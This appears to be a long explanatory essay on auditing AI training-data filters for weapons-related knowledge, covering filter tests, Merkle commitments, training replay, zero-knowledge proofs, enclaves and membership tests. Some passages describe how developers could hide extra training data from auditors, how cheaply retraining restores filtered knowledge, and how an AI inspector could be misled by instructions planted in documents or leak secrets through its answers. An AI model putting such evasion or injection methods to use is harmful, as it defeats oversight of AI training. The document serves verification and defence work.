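That inference is reasonable, but it depends on the test. On multiple-choice questions chosen to be hard to guess, where chance is 25%, accuracy fell from 43% without filtering to about 35% with the strong filter and 34% with the weak one. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, accuracy fell from 36% to 24% with the strong filter and 27% with the weak one, both close to chance.

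#### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic found a more serious mismatch between a classifier's test score and its usefulness. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried six ways of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They had no labelled documents, so they used a language model to write some. The model produced the harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions, and a version without the usual refusals produced the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge also used in *Deep Ignorance*.

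They compared the methods by F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

A large model given written instructions on what counts as harmful scored highest, at 0.96. A much smaller model trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. The large model was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the researchers used the small one to scan everything and tried adding the large one as a second step.

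To test the filters, Chen and colleagues trained new models on the filtered data. The second step made the results worse, and models trained with it scored slightly higher on WMDP than models trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because the real documents differed from the synthetic ones (distribution shift). They add that harm may be too subtle to define in a prompt, whereas a model can learn it from examples.

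The slight rise could be chance, but the two-step filter did not reduce the models' knowledge, which nobody could have predicted from an F1 score of 0.96. An auditor who saw only the synthetic test would have recommended the wrong filter.

The researchers chose the small model alone. At a threshold of 0.939, it lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on tests of harmless knowledge. Since guessing gives 25%, they describe this as a 33% reduction:

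(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33.

They also read some of the documents the filter flagged and found that these matched what they wanted to remove. Such a review can show good precision but can't measure recall. WMDP questions supplied both the harmful test documents and the final evaluation, so the experiment provides little evidence about hazards that WMDP does not cover.

Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards at Anthropic, later gave a less encouraging account on X. He wrote that removing only text directly about chemical and biological weapons had relatively small effects on what models could do in those fields, and that removing enough to matter would probably have meant losing a very broad range of biology and chemistry. Outsiders cannot check this because the post gives no model sizes, filter settings or scores. His account is compatible with the published experiment, whose result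 can be described as a drop of either 2.9 percentage points or a third.

### How to audit a filter

Before the auditor hands over any test material, the developer should freeze the filter by committing to exact versions of its code, blocklist, classifier and threshold. Otherwise the developer could adjust the filter to pass the audit. The audit has four parts.

#### Blind test documents

The auditor prepares documents the developer has never seen, mixes them with ordinary web pages and runs everything through the whole filter. Some of the prepared documents should be hazardous, or safe stand-ins for hazardous text, and others should be harmless texts that use the same vocabulary, such as news about an epidemic.

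The variety of the test set matters more than its size, so it should include several languages, forum posts, lecture transcripts, badly scanned pages and long harmless documents with one relevant passage. If the filter catches 285 of 300 hazardous documents, its recall on such documents is 95%, with a confidence interval from about 92% to 97%. But if only 30 of the 300 are in Russian and the filter catches them all, it could still be missing up to 10% of Russian documents like these.

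For every hazardous document the filter missed, the auditor notes which stage let it through. Errors accumulate across stages. If the blocklist flags 98% of hazardous documents and the classifier removes 90% of those, the filter removes about 88%. A better classifier would not help with documents that the blocklist never flagged.

The developer can keep a copy of any document it processes, so the auditor needs new documents for each audit unless the test runs inside a secure enclave.

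#### Re-running the filter

Even a good filter doesn't help with data the developer never ran it on. To check for this, the auditor runs the frozen filter on a random sample of the raw data and compares the results with the logs. If all 3,000 documents in a sample match, probably less than 0.1% of the corpus is mismatched.

A random sample of the whole dataset could still miss a serious gap in the filtering. A collection of licensed journals might make up less than 0.1% of the documents but contain much of the hazardous text, and the developer might have exempted it from the filter because it trusted the publisher. The auditor should therefore draw a separate sample from each source.

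A few mismatches near the threshold are normal, since the same model can give slightly different scores on different hardware. A document that scored 0.2 in the log and 0.9 in the test suggests that the developer used another version of the classifier. If a document logged as removed is still in the retained set, the developer needs to explain why.

All this requires the raw data, which the court in Kadrey v. Meta did not make Meta hand over. If the developer has deleted the raw data, the auditor can still run the filter on the retained set, where every document should pass. This would reveal batches that skipped the filter, but not harmless documents that were removed without reason.

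#### Documents near the threshold

The auditor next reads documents that scored just above and just below the threshold. If the two groups are about equally hazardous, the developer could lower the threshold and remove more hazardous text, with a similar proportion of harmless text among the additional removals. The developer should be able to explain why it did not set the threshold lower.

The developer can help by reporting how many documents the filter would remove at several other thresholds. Comparing its threshold with another company's is pointless when the scores come from different classifiers. Anthropic's threshold of 0.939 isn't necessarily more lenient than the 0.0105 in *Deep Ignorance*, because a document that scores 0.9 on one classifier might score 0.01 on the other.

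#### The discarded set

A random sample of the discarded set gives the filter's precision on real data. Combined with the sample of the retained set described in the previous section, it also gives recall on the real corpus, which neither research team measured.

Suppose the filter discarded 5 million documents and experts find that 2% of a sample of them are hazardous. This implies that the filter removed about 100,000 hazardous documents. If the other sample suggests that 4,000 remain, recall is 100,000/104,000, or 96%. The earlier example put the number remaining between 800 and 11,700, so recall could be anywhere from about 90% to 99%, before allowing for error in the 2%. This estimate has an advantage over the blind test because it does not depend on how closely the auditor's documents resemble the corpus.

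The discarded documents also show how much useful material the filter removed. A developer that removes most of its public-health material makes its model less useful, and may be under pressure to loosen the filter next time. The auditor should break the discarded documents down by source and language. *Deep Ignorance* notes, for instance, that translation exercises might confuse a classifier trained only on English.

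### A test in which both sides kept secrets

The people who know most about weapons often cannot share what they know. Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, partly solved this problem by building a classifier together. They announced it on August 21, 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025). The classifier screens users' conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, rather than training data, but an auditor of a data filter would face much the same problem.

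The NNSA had to protect classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. After its staff had tested Claude for a year, the NNSA wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level it could share. Anthropic built the classifier from that list. It then generated test prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether each score fitted the prompt. Anthropic made changes and the two repeated the process. They used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

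The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. These figures imply that about 73% of the 300 prompts were concerning and only about 80 were harmless. By the rule of three, zero false alarms on 80 prompts is compatible with a false-alarm rate of almost 4%, which would be very high for a service where nearly every conversation is harmless.

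The classifier did raise false alarms in real use. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, classified them as harmless. As in the filtering experiment, synthetic examples had been clearer than real text.

The NNSA also had a weaker role than an independent auditor would. Anthropic wrote the test prompts, starting from the agency's examples, and changed the classifier between rounds. It does not say whether the prompts behind the final figures had also been used to make those changes. The closest thing to a blind test happened by chance, when Anthropic's own testers sent concerning prompts without knowing that the classifier was running. The classifier flagged them, but Anthropic does not say how many there were.

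For a data filter, the agency could go further by writing the test documents itself and withholding them from the developer. The developer would supply the frozen filter, the agency would run it on its own secure computers, and the developer would learn only the share of documents caught in each broad category. The developer would have to trust the agency with the filter, which is less sensitive than the corpus.

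### When the filter removes words instead of documents

The filter described so far keeps or removes whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens, so a long and useful document can stay in the corpus without its few hazardous sentences. As an example of how much a model can learn from fragments, they cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI model that picked up basic French from scattered phrases in English documents.

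They tested two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the hazardous tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each hazardous token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while keeping knowledge of biology.

With token removal, the largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The document classifier nevertheless had the higher F1 score on its test, 0.941 against the token classifier's 0.894. The scores measure performance on different tasks, so they are a poor guide to which filter removes more knowledge.

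To check token filtering, an auditor has to read the training code as well as the data. Under loss masking, the hazardous text stays in the stored corpus, with a mark beside each token that the model should not learn. An auditor who searched the corpus would find the text and might wrongly conclude that the filter had failed. Even if the marks were all correct, the training program could ignore them.

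When a filter replaces parts of a document with placeholders, the auditor needs the original text to judge what was removed. Reviewers also need the surrounding sentences, since a word like "virus" could refer to a disease or to malicious software. The discarded set then consists of millions of fragments, and the residual rate needs a new definition. The rate could be the hazardous share of the tokens the model learned from, or the share of documents that still contain a hazardous passage. The second is easier for an expert to judge.

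The marks will contain errors. Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens, and software had produced those labels too. Even a small increase in random errors in the classifier's decisions made the filter much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold, but this loses more harmless text.

They also point out that a document filter's classifier looks for text about a topic, while the aim is to remove text that teaches a skill. Some text may teach the skill without mentioning the topic. The classifier will miss that text, and so will an auditor who uses the developer's definition of the hazard.

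A newer method would change the audit again. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument", since a developer that wants one model with advanced virology and one without has to train each separately. In the method Anthropic researched with the company AE Studio, text on each sensitive subject updates only a separate module of the model, which the developer can later delete. An auditor would then check which text went to which module, and whether the correct modules were deleted from the released copy. The researchers tested the method on models of up to 5 billion parameters, and Anthropic has not used it in its products.

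### What a well-run filter does not prove about the model

Even if a filter passes every test above, the model may still help with something dangerous, because users can supply the missing knowledge in the prompt. *Deep Ignorance* found that circuit breaking, a safeguard added after training, made models worse at using information supplied this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and put the relevant text in the prompt.

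Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that it may work for precise facts, which come from relatively few documents, but not for tendencies such as writing abusive text. In earlier experiments by other teams, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into giving harmful answers. An auditor should not assume that a developer's hate speech filter works because filtering worked for weapons knowledge.

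#### Protein models

The clearest evidence on retraining comes from models trained on proteins rather than text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained versions of one such model, ESM-2, with and without proteins from viruses. Public databases record which organism a protein comes from, so this filter's target was much more clearly defined than that of any filter for web text.

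The filter worked as intended, making the models worse at predicting viral proteins but leaving them about as good at predicting others. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models grew as model size increased from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Removing some groups of viruses had little effect on the model's predictions for the rest.

The researchers then trained the filtered models on the proteins they had left out. This restored almost all of the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing time even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. The study measured predictions about proteins, not anyone's ability to cause harm. The researchers trained each model only once.

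Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports a similar weakness. Its researchers found that some of the knowledge they looked for came back with little retraining, and that some had never been fully removed.

#### The price of the missing data

Text models may be harder to restore, but the computing power is cheap for them too. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that an attacker could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100. Their estimate covers one retraining run of about 300 million tokens, and *Deep Ignorance* found that the filtered models stayed below the unfiltered one after that much retraining. The estimate is therefore best read as the cost of a serious attempt, not of a complete recovery.

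Both teams agree that the price does not include obtaining the data. Viral protein sequences are mostly public, but retraining a text model requires finding and selecting the right documents. *Deep Ignorance* notes that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to produce, and that truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. The documents a developer filtered out could save an attacker much of that work, so an auditor who asks the developer to keep them should also check how well the developer guards them.

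## Showing that the inspected corpus is the one used in training

An auditor can inspect a corpus carefully and still learn nothing about the model, because the developer may have trained it on other data. The developer could show the auditor a clean corpus and train on a different one, train on both, or leave one folder out of what the auditor sees. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, describes a developer that trains first on privately scraped text and then on the trust's data. An auditor who inspected only the trust's data would find nothing wrong.

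A developer can easily use a commitment to show that a corpus has not changed since a certain date. Showing that a training run used that corpus is much harder, and experiments so far cover only fairly small models or short fine-tuning runs.

### Commitments and Merkle trees

Developers can build a commitment from hashes, the same short strings inspectors use to find exact copies of known works. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 32-byte hashes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a developer that publishes a file's hash cannot later pass off a different file as the original. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) adds a random number, called a nonce, to the data before hashing it. Without the nonce, an outsider could guess a document, hash it and see whether the guess was right.

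One hash of the whole corpus would be awkward, because the auditor would need the whole corpus to check it. A Merkle tree lets the auditor check one document at a time. With eight documents, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each document together with its nonce, which gives eight hashes.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four.
3. It repeats this until one hash, the root, is left. It then publishes the root.
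4. Later, the auditor asks for document 3. The developer hands over the document, its nonce and three hashes: the one for document 4, the one covering documents 1 and 2, and the one covering documents 5 to 8.
5. The auditor hashes document 3, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

Doubling the corpus adds only one hash to this proof. For 400 million documents, log₂(400,000,000) is about 28.6, so the developer sends 29 hashes, or 928 bytes. For Reflection's pool of 97 billion web documents, it would send 37 hashes.

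The proof shows that document 3 held that place in the list when the developer published the root, but not that the list is complete or that the developer trained on it. A developer could leave a folder of hazardous papers out of the tree, and every proof would still be valid.

The auditor should also ask for the root before training starts, because a developer that publishes it afterwards has had time to assemble a cleaner corpus. If the developer adds data during training, it needs a new root for each addition.

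### Re-running parts of the training

Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. An auditor who has two neighbouring checkpoints and the data used between them can repeat that stretch of training from the first checkpoint and see whether the result matches the second. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) explains that researchers first developed this check, known as proof of learning, to settle who owns a model.

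Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned it into a check on the data, which they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives the auditor a transcript with the data, the code and the checkpoints. Suppose a segment starts at checkpoint *W*₀ and ends at *W*₁, and the auditor's repeat of it ends at *Ŵ*. The auditor computes

error = ‖*Ŵ* − *W*₁‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*₀‖ + ‖*W*₁ − *W*₀‖),

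which is the distance between the two results divided by the average distance the weights moved. Identical training runs rarely give identical weights, because of small differences in how processors round and add numbers. The auditor therefore has to accept errors below some tolerance.

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the original, so Choi and colleagues added two cheaper checks.

#### A seed made from the data

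Training starts from random weights and processes the documents in random order. Choi and colleagues require the developer to derive both from a seed, which it computes by hashing the hashes of all the documents together with a short number of its choice. Changing a single character in one document produces a completely different order. A developer that trained on one corpus therefore cannot easily invent a second corpus that would produce the same weights if training were done honestly. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for the document hashes, so that the developer can reveal only the documents the auditor needs.

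#### Fresh memories

The other check relies on the fact that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, an advantage that then fades. Choi and colleagues measure this advantage by subtracting the model's loss (prediction error) on the text from its average loss on texts kept out of training. In their experiments on GPT-2 and on models of up to 1 billion parameters from the Pythia family, the advantage peaked at the checkpoint right after the model trained on the text. If the developer invented a checkpoint or skipped much of the data, the peak is missing. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the computation used in the original run.

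#### Hidden additions

The memory check can't reveal extra data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test. This is a serious gap for a filtering claim, since hidden extra data is what the auditor fears. Choi and colleagues simulated such an attack on a small GPT-2 model by adding 5% of computer code (roughly 25 million tokens) to one segment. The weights moved noticeably more than usual in that segment, and repeating the segment confirmed the cheating. But a developer could hide the jump by leaving out as much declared data as it added. Choi and colleagues concede that their method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments.

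The amount of hazardous text could easily be that small. In *Deep Ignorance*, retraining on 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the 550 billion used in the original training, partly restored the knowledge that filtering had kept from the models.

The method also requires the auditor to have access to the data and the weights, and hardware that can repeat a training segment. It does not cover reinforcement learning, where the data does not exist until training is under way.

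#### What newer systems add

Newer systems remove much of the tolerance. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) forced the arithmetic to run in a fixed order and reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. With exact replay, even one extra document should cause a visible mismatch at the step where the developer used it.

The auditor still has to pick that step. In *ReplayAudit*'s design, the developer seals its records before a public source of random numbers determines which steps the auditor will repeat. An auditor who draws 10 steps out of 200 has a 5% chance of catching a single bad step, and a 41% chance of catching at least one if there are ten. The researchers tried to improve the odds by favouring steps with odd-looking records. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, they flagged 9 of the 15 steps with a tampered learning rate but only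 1 of the 15 where the developer had skipped the update. They did not test how odd the records would look for steps with hidden documents.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record every step of a pretraining run as it happens. Each record contains hashes of the data and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. A checking program repeats a random 1% of the steps. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the slowdown was at most 19%. Liu and Sharma found that the memory check of Choi and colleagues could not reliably detect added data, while their system caught additions, removals and swaps at nearly the rates their theory predicts.

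If an auditor checks 1% of training steps at random and the developer cheats in *k* steps, the chance that the auditor misses all of them is 0.99^*k*. At the batch size in the GPT-2 experiment, about 490,000 tokens, the 300 million tokens from *Deep Ignorance* would fill 610 steps, and the developer would go undetected only 0.2% of the time. With batches ten times as large, the same tokens would fill 61 steps, and the developer would go undetected more than half the time. The auditor can make detection more likely by checking more steps, but this takes more work.

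Outsiders can also use the record to check whether the training run included a particular text. The check finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded copy.

The weak point of *Training Witnesses* is the checking program, which runs on the developer's own machines. Liu and Sharma disguise its code to make tampering difficult, and they acknowledge assuming that the developer can't forge its behaviour. A large company with skilled engineers and a lot at stake might be able to forge it.

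Another remedy is to gather evidence outside the developer's software. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, proposes devices that record traffic between the computers in a data centre. The auditor would pick random parts of this record and repeat the computation behind them on machines with no network connection. MIRI keeps cryptographic proofs as a fallback, to be used once they mature.

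### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data it used. The auditor would not have to see the corpus or the weights.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called ZKAUDIT. It has two parts. In the training part, the developer publishes a commitment to every training example and takes the examples in an order set by public random numbers. For each batch, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights and the committed examples. This part ends with a commitment to the finished weights.

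In the audit part, someone proposes a function of the data and the weights. The developer computes it in private and publishes the result, with a proof that the computation used the same data and weights as before. For a data filter, the function could run a hazard classifier over every document and count those that score above a threshold.

If training starts from random weights, a ZKAUDIT proof shows that nothing outside the committed list could have influenced the model. ZKAUDIT also allows a developer to start from a public pretrained model, but the proof then covers only the later training. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also note that the proofs reveal the model's architecture and do not protect against harmful examples planted in the committed data.

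The models were MobileNet v2, an image classifier with a few million parameters, and a simple recommender system. A copyright audit of 1,020 flower pictures, which checked that none resembled a given work, cost $108, or about 11 cents a picture. At that price, auditing 400 million documents would cost about $42 million, and auditing a random sample of 300,000 would cost about $32,000. These estimates are only rough, because text classifiers have different costs.

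#### How far this is from a frontier model

Proving the training takes far more computation than proving the audit. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to prove that a committed model came from a committed dataset. For large language models, the nearest equivalent is VeriLoRA, which covers LoRA fine-tuning, where the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the main model unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the computation for VeriLoRA's proofs at about 1,000 times that of the training step.

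Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, say that proving the full training process takes too much computation to be practical for large language models. In their method, the developer instead commits to the finished weights before the auditor picks some texts, then proves the model's loss on those texts. This helps verify the corpus only if the auditor can infer something about it from the loss.

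| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAUDIT | One update on one image | MobileNet v2 | 48 to 328 seconds, depending on precision |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | One training step | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | Language models, 3 to 13 billion parameters | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Liang and colleagues | Loss on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

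Checking a finished proof takes well under a second in most of these systems. Producing the proofs is harder, because the developer would need them for a very large number of training steps on a much larger model.

Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, try to avoid proving every training step. As the title suggests, their method relies on the model being close to the best solution for its data. That would be hard to apply to large language models, which have no single best solution.

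#### A design for pretraining

Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, cite an estimate that proving a training run would multiply its cost by about 500,000. For a $100 million run, that would be $50 trillion. They think this cost comes from the usual approach and can be avoided.

Under their design, the developer publishes Merkle roots of the dataset, the starting weights and the architecture. During training, it commits to intermediate results in every layer, while recording devices hash the traffic between computers. The auditor then challenges randomly chosen steps. The developer repeats each one on its own processors and proves that a random selection of the numbers is correct. They estimate that training a model with 405 billion parameters would cost 2% to 10% more, mainly because exact repetition slows the processors.

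The design could cover a filtering claim directly. Before training, the developer would promise that the share of documents flagged by a public classifier is below some limit. It would then prove the classifier's results on a random sample from the committed dataset.

They suggest calculating the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula that gives very loose bounds for rare events. If a sample of 300,000 documents contains no hits, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.22%, while the rule of three gives 0.001%. In a corpus of 400 million documents, the first bound allows up to about 890,000 hazardous documents and the second up to 4,000. A developer using this design should therefore prove the number of hits and let the auditor calculate the bound.

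Most of this has not been built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable prototype within about 36 months if researchers solve 13 open problems. The riskiest is a proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how to adjust each weight, for a model with at least a million parameters. They write that nobody has demonstrated such a proof, presumably meaning with the floating-point arithmetic used in training, since other teams have done it with simplified whole-number arithmetic. Their design also leaves out reinforcement learning and mixture-of-experts models. The latter, which include many leading models, use only some of their parameters for each token.

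Fine-tuning is a more realistic place to start. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme in which the proof fails if the developer uses an example outside the permitted set or exceeds a quota. But a proof about fine-tuning doesn't cover the pretraining corpus, where most of the hazardous text would be.

### Secure enclaves

Enclaves run programs at close to normal speed, so they avoid most of the extra computation that cryptographic proofs require. But the auditor has to trust the company that made the processor.

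Trust in the enclave depends on attestation. When an enclave loads a program, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the program both sides approved, which will differ if the developer has changed even one line of code.

#### Audits of model weights

A white paper from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain describes how an auditor could use enclaves to examine a model, though it concerns model weights, not training data. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) summarises the design for Tinfoil, the company that supplied the enclave platform and has an interest in its success. The developer provides the weights and the software that runs the model, while the auditor provides the test questions and the code that puts them to the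 model. Both approve the computation, and only the agreed results leave the enclave.

The auditor could also record some of the model's internal activity, within limits on what information may be taken out. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes a similar design, meant to help auditors find problems such as hazardous knowledge that a developer did not fully remove.

Pour Demain tested the idea on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters. Enclave protection slowed the model by about a third when the auditor's tools for recording internal activity were running, and by about 7% in ordinary use. Most of the extra delay came from the encrypted traffic those tools add between the main processor and the graphics processors.

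Developers have also begun to use the technique on their own models. The trial by OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute described earlier used an old public model as a stand-in. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it calls the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model in *Building trust in proprietary model benchmarks using cryptographically secure environments*.

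#### What would change for a corpus

An auditor of an open-weight model can check that the enclave holds the right weights by hashing the public download, but a corpus has no public copy to compare it with. Attestation proves which program ran, but not that its input was genuine. The enclave could hash every document as it reads and compare the result with the published Merkle root, but a match would show only that the developer supplied the documents it had committed to.

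Speed should be less of a problem. A classifier that reads documents in large batches doesn't need the tools that caused most of the delay in Pour Demain's test, so the slowdown would probably be closer to 7%.

The developer would have to train inside enclaves to show that the model came from the inspected corpus. The approved program would accept only documents that match the root, train the model on them and sign a hash of the finished weights. Anyone could then download an open-weight model, hash its weights and compare the result with the signed hash. For a closed model, the auditor would also need evidence that the developer's service runs those weights.

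The trials described above only ran finished models. Training a frontier model this way would require protected links between thousands of processors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that only a handful of companies make suitable chips, which is a problem if countries want to check on each other. They expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years.

#### Attacks on the hardware

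Researchers have repeatedly broken into enclaves. In some attacks, the attacker works out secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing or its pattern of memory use. Others require physical access, for example to place a device between the processor and its memory. The most damaging attacks recover the key that signs attestations, which lets the attacker make any program look like the approved one.

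Cloud customers can usually rely on the data centre's operator to keep intruders away from the machines, but in an audit at the developer's premises, the operator is the developer being inspected. The auditor could ask to run the enclave in a neutral data centre, though developers may not want to send a corpus there. Manufacturers fix many software flaws, but physical attacks are harder to rule out, so inspectors might also seal the machines or visit without warning.

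### An AI model as the inspector

A program that counts keywords gives a crude answer, and human experts can read only a small sample. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that an AI system could work with the sensitive data in a closed environment and release only a harmless final result. The paper estimates that this could be ready in one to four years.

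For a data filter, the two sides would agree on a model, its instructions and the format of its answers. An enclave would run the model on documents from the committed corpus. The enclave might release only the number of hazardous documents in each broad category and then delete everything else.

Such an inspector has several weaknesses.

A model inspecting the corpus may follow instructions it finds there, such as a sentence in a web page telling it to call the page harmless. Such sentences exist on the open web, and a dishonest developer could add more. If the inspector is an open-weight model, which both sides can examine beforehand, the developer can also test instructions on its own copy until one works. The auditor can make this harder by requiring the developer to commit to the corpus before learning which model will read it.

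If a sealed inspector released only a count of flagged documents, nobody could check its mistakes. When hazardous documents are rare, false alarms far outnumber real hits, so the count could make a clean corpus look terrible. Experts would still need to read the flagged documents, perhaps in a secure room. The developer could also appeal against a flag by giving the inspecting model more context, but the auditor should count the appeals, because a developer could use them to search for wording that gets a document through.

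**The answer itself can leak information.** A model that favours one side could signal a secret through its choice of words or numbers. A yes-or-no answer limits the leak to one bit per run, but the auditor then learns very little about what is wrong.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that the models capable enough for the work may not be the ones both sides trust.

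### Testing whether the model recognises a text

An outsider with no access to the corpus can still run a membership test, which checks the finished model for signs that it was trained on a particular text. The test could reveal that a developer trained on documents missing from its committed list.

Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, used such a test to check whether OpenAI had trained on paywalled books. They divided 34 books from O'Reilly Media, the technical publisher that one of them founded, into 13,962 paragraphs. Another model wrote three paraphrases of each paragraph. The OpenAI model had to pick the original from the four versions, which the researchers presented in all 24 possible orders. A model trained on a book should do better at this than one that was not.

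Some models are good at identifying human writing whether or not they were trained on it, so the researchers compared books published before a model's training cutoff with books published after it, which could not have been in its training data. They report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen earlier book scores higher than a randomly chosen later one, which would be 50% if the model were guessing.

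| Model | Paywalled text | Free previews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 54% | 64% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 56% | 55% |

The researchers conclude that GPT-4o had probably seen many of the paywalled books. They note that excerpts might also have reached OpenAI through users' questions.

A test with an AUROC of 82% gives good evidence about a collection of books but weak evidence about any one of them. If the scores for books in the training data and books outside it follow bell curves of equal width, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the books outside the training data will catch only about 36% of the books in it. Suppose an auditor tests 100 texts, of which the developer used 10. The test would flag about four of those 10 and four or five of the other 90, so a flagged text would more likely than not be one the developer didn't use.

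The comparison by date can also mislead, because technical writing changes over time and older language may be more familiar to a model. Rosenblat and colleagues point out that GPT-4o Mini has the same cutoff as GPT-4o but scored near chance. This is some reassurance, but a smaller model may be worse at detecting changes in language as well as at memorizing books. The GPT-4o sample was also lopsided, with 8,985 paragraphs from before the cutoff and only 1,977 from after it, perhaps five books' worth.

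GPT-4o Mini's result also shows why a failed test doesn't prove that a text was absent from the training data. The researchers acknowledge that the model may have trained on the books but been too small to memorize them. A text that appeared once in a large corpus may leave no measurable trace in the finished model, even if it was detectable in a checkpoint saved soon after the model trained on it.

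To check a filtering claim, the auditor could test the model on papers that the developer says it removed and compare the results with those for similar papers published after the cutoff. This is easier with an open-weight model, because the auditor can measure the model's loss on each text directly instead of quizzing it. For a closed model, the proof from Liang and colleagues could supply the loss without revealing the weights. If the model did much better on many of the removed papers than on the newer ones, the auditor would have good reason to demand the training records. A much better result on only one paper might only mean that someone had quoted it on a web page that the filter rightly kept.

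## Trade secrets and the terms of confidentiality

Developers often object that audits would expose trade secrets, because an audit currently requires them to show outsiders their data, their filter or at least some results. This objection is much stronger against publishing the information than against showing it to an auditor who has promised to keep it confidential. Cryptographic proofs may eventually let an auditor check a corpus without seeing it.

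### What makes information a trade secret

US federal law and California law use nearly the same test. Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets the same two conditions. None of these laws protects facts that people in the field generally know. No office registers trade secrets, so a company can apply the label to almost anything until someone challenges it in court.

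Publishing a trade secret ends its legal protection. In Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a dispute over data that a pesticide maker had given to a federal agency, the US Supreme Court explained that an owner loses the right to a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no duty to protect it.

Companies routinely disclose trade secrets to people who have a duty to keep them confidential. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the AI company xAI says its employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need, for as long as a project requires. xAI cites Whyte v. Schlage Lock, a 2002 California decision that counted similar "need to know" limits as reasonable steps to protect secrecy. An auditor who signs similar terms and gets similarly limited access is in much the same legal position as an employee. A developer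 that admitted auditors without a contract would take a real risk, because a rival could later argue that the developer had not tried to keep the secret.

### Which parts of a corpus are sensitive

xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods for cleaning and refining them. It also argues that its mixture of public and non-public data would be extremely valuable to competitors. A mixture can be a secret even when every ingredient is public, since finding a good one takes expensive experiments.

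A safety auditor needs some of this information but not all of it.

| Information | Why a rival would want it | What a safety auditor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | To acquire the same data | A complete list, to check that no source skipped the filter |
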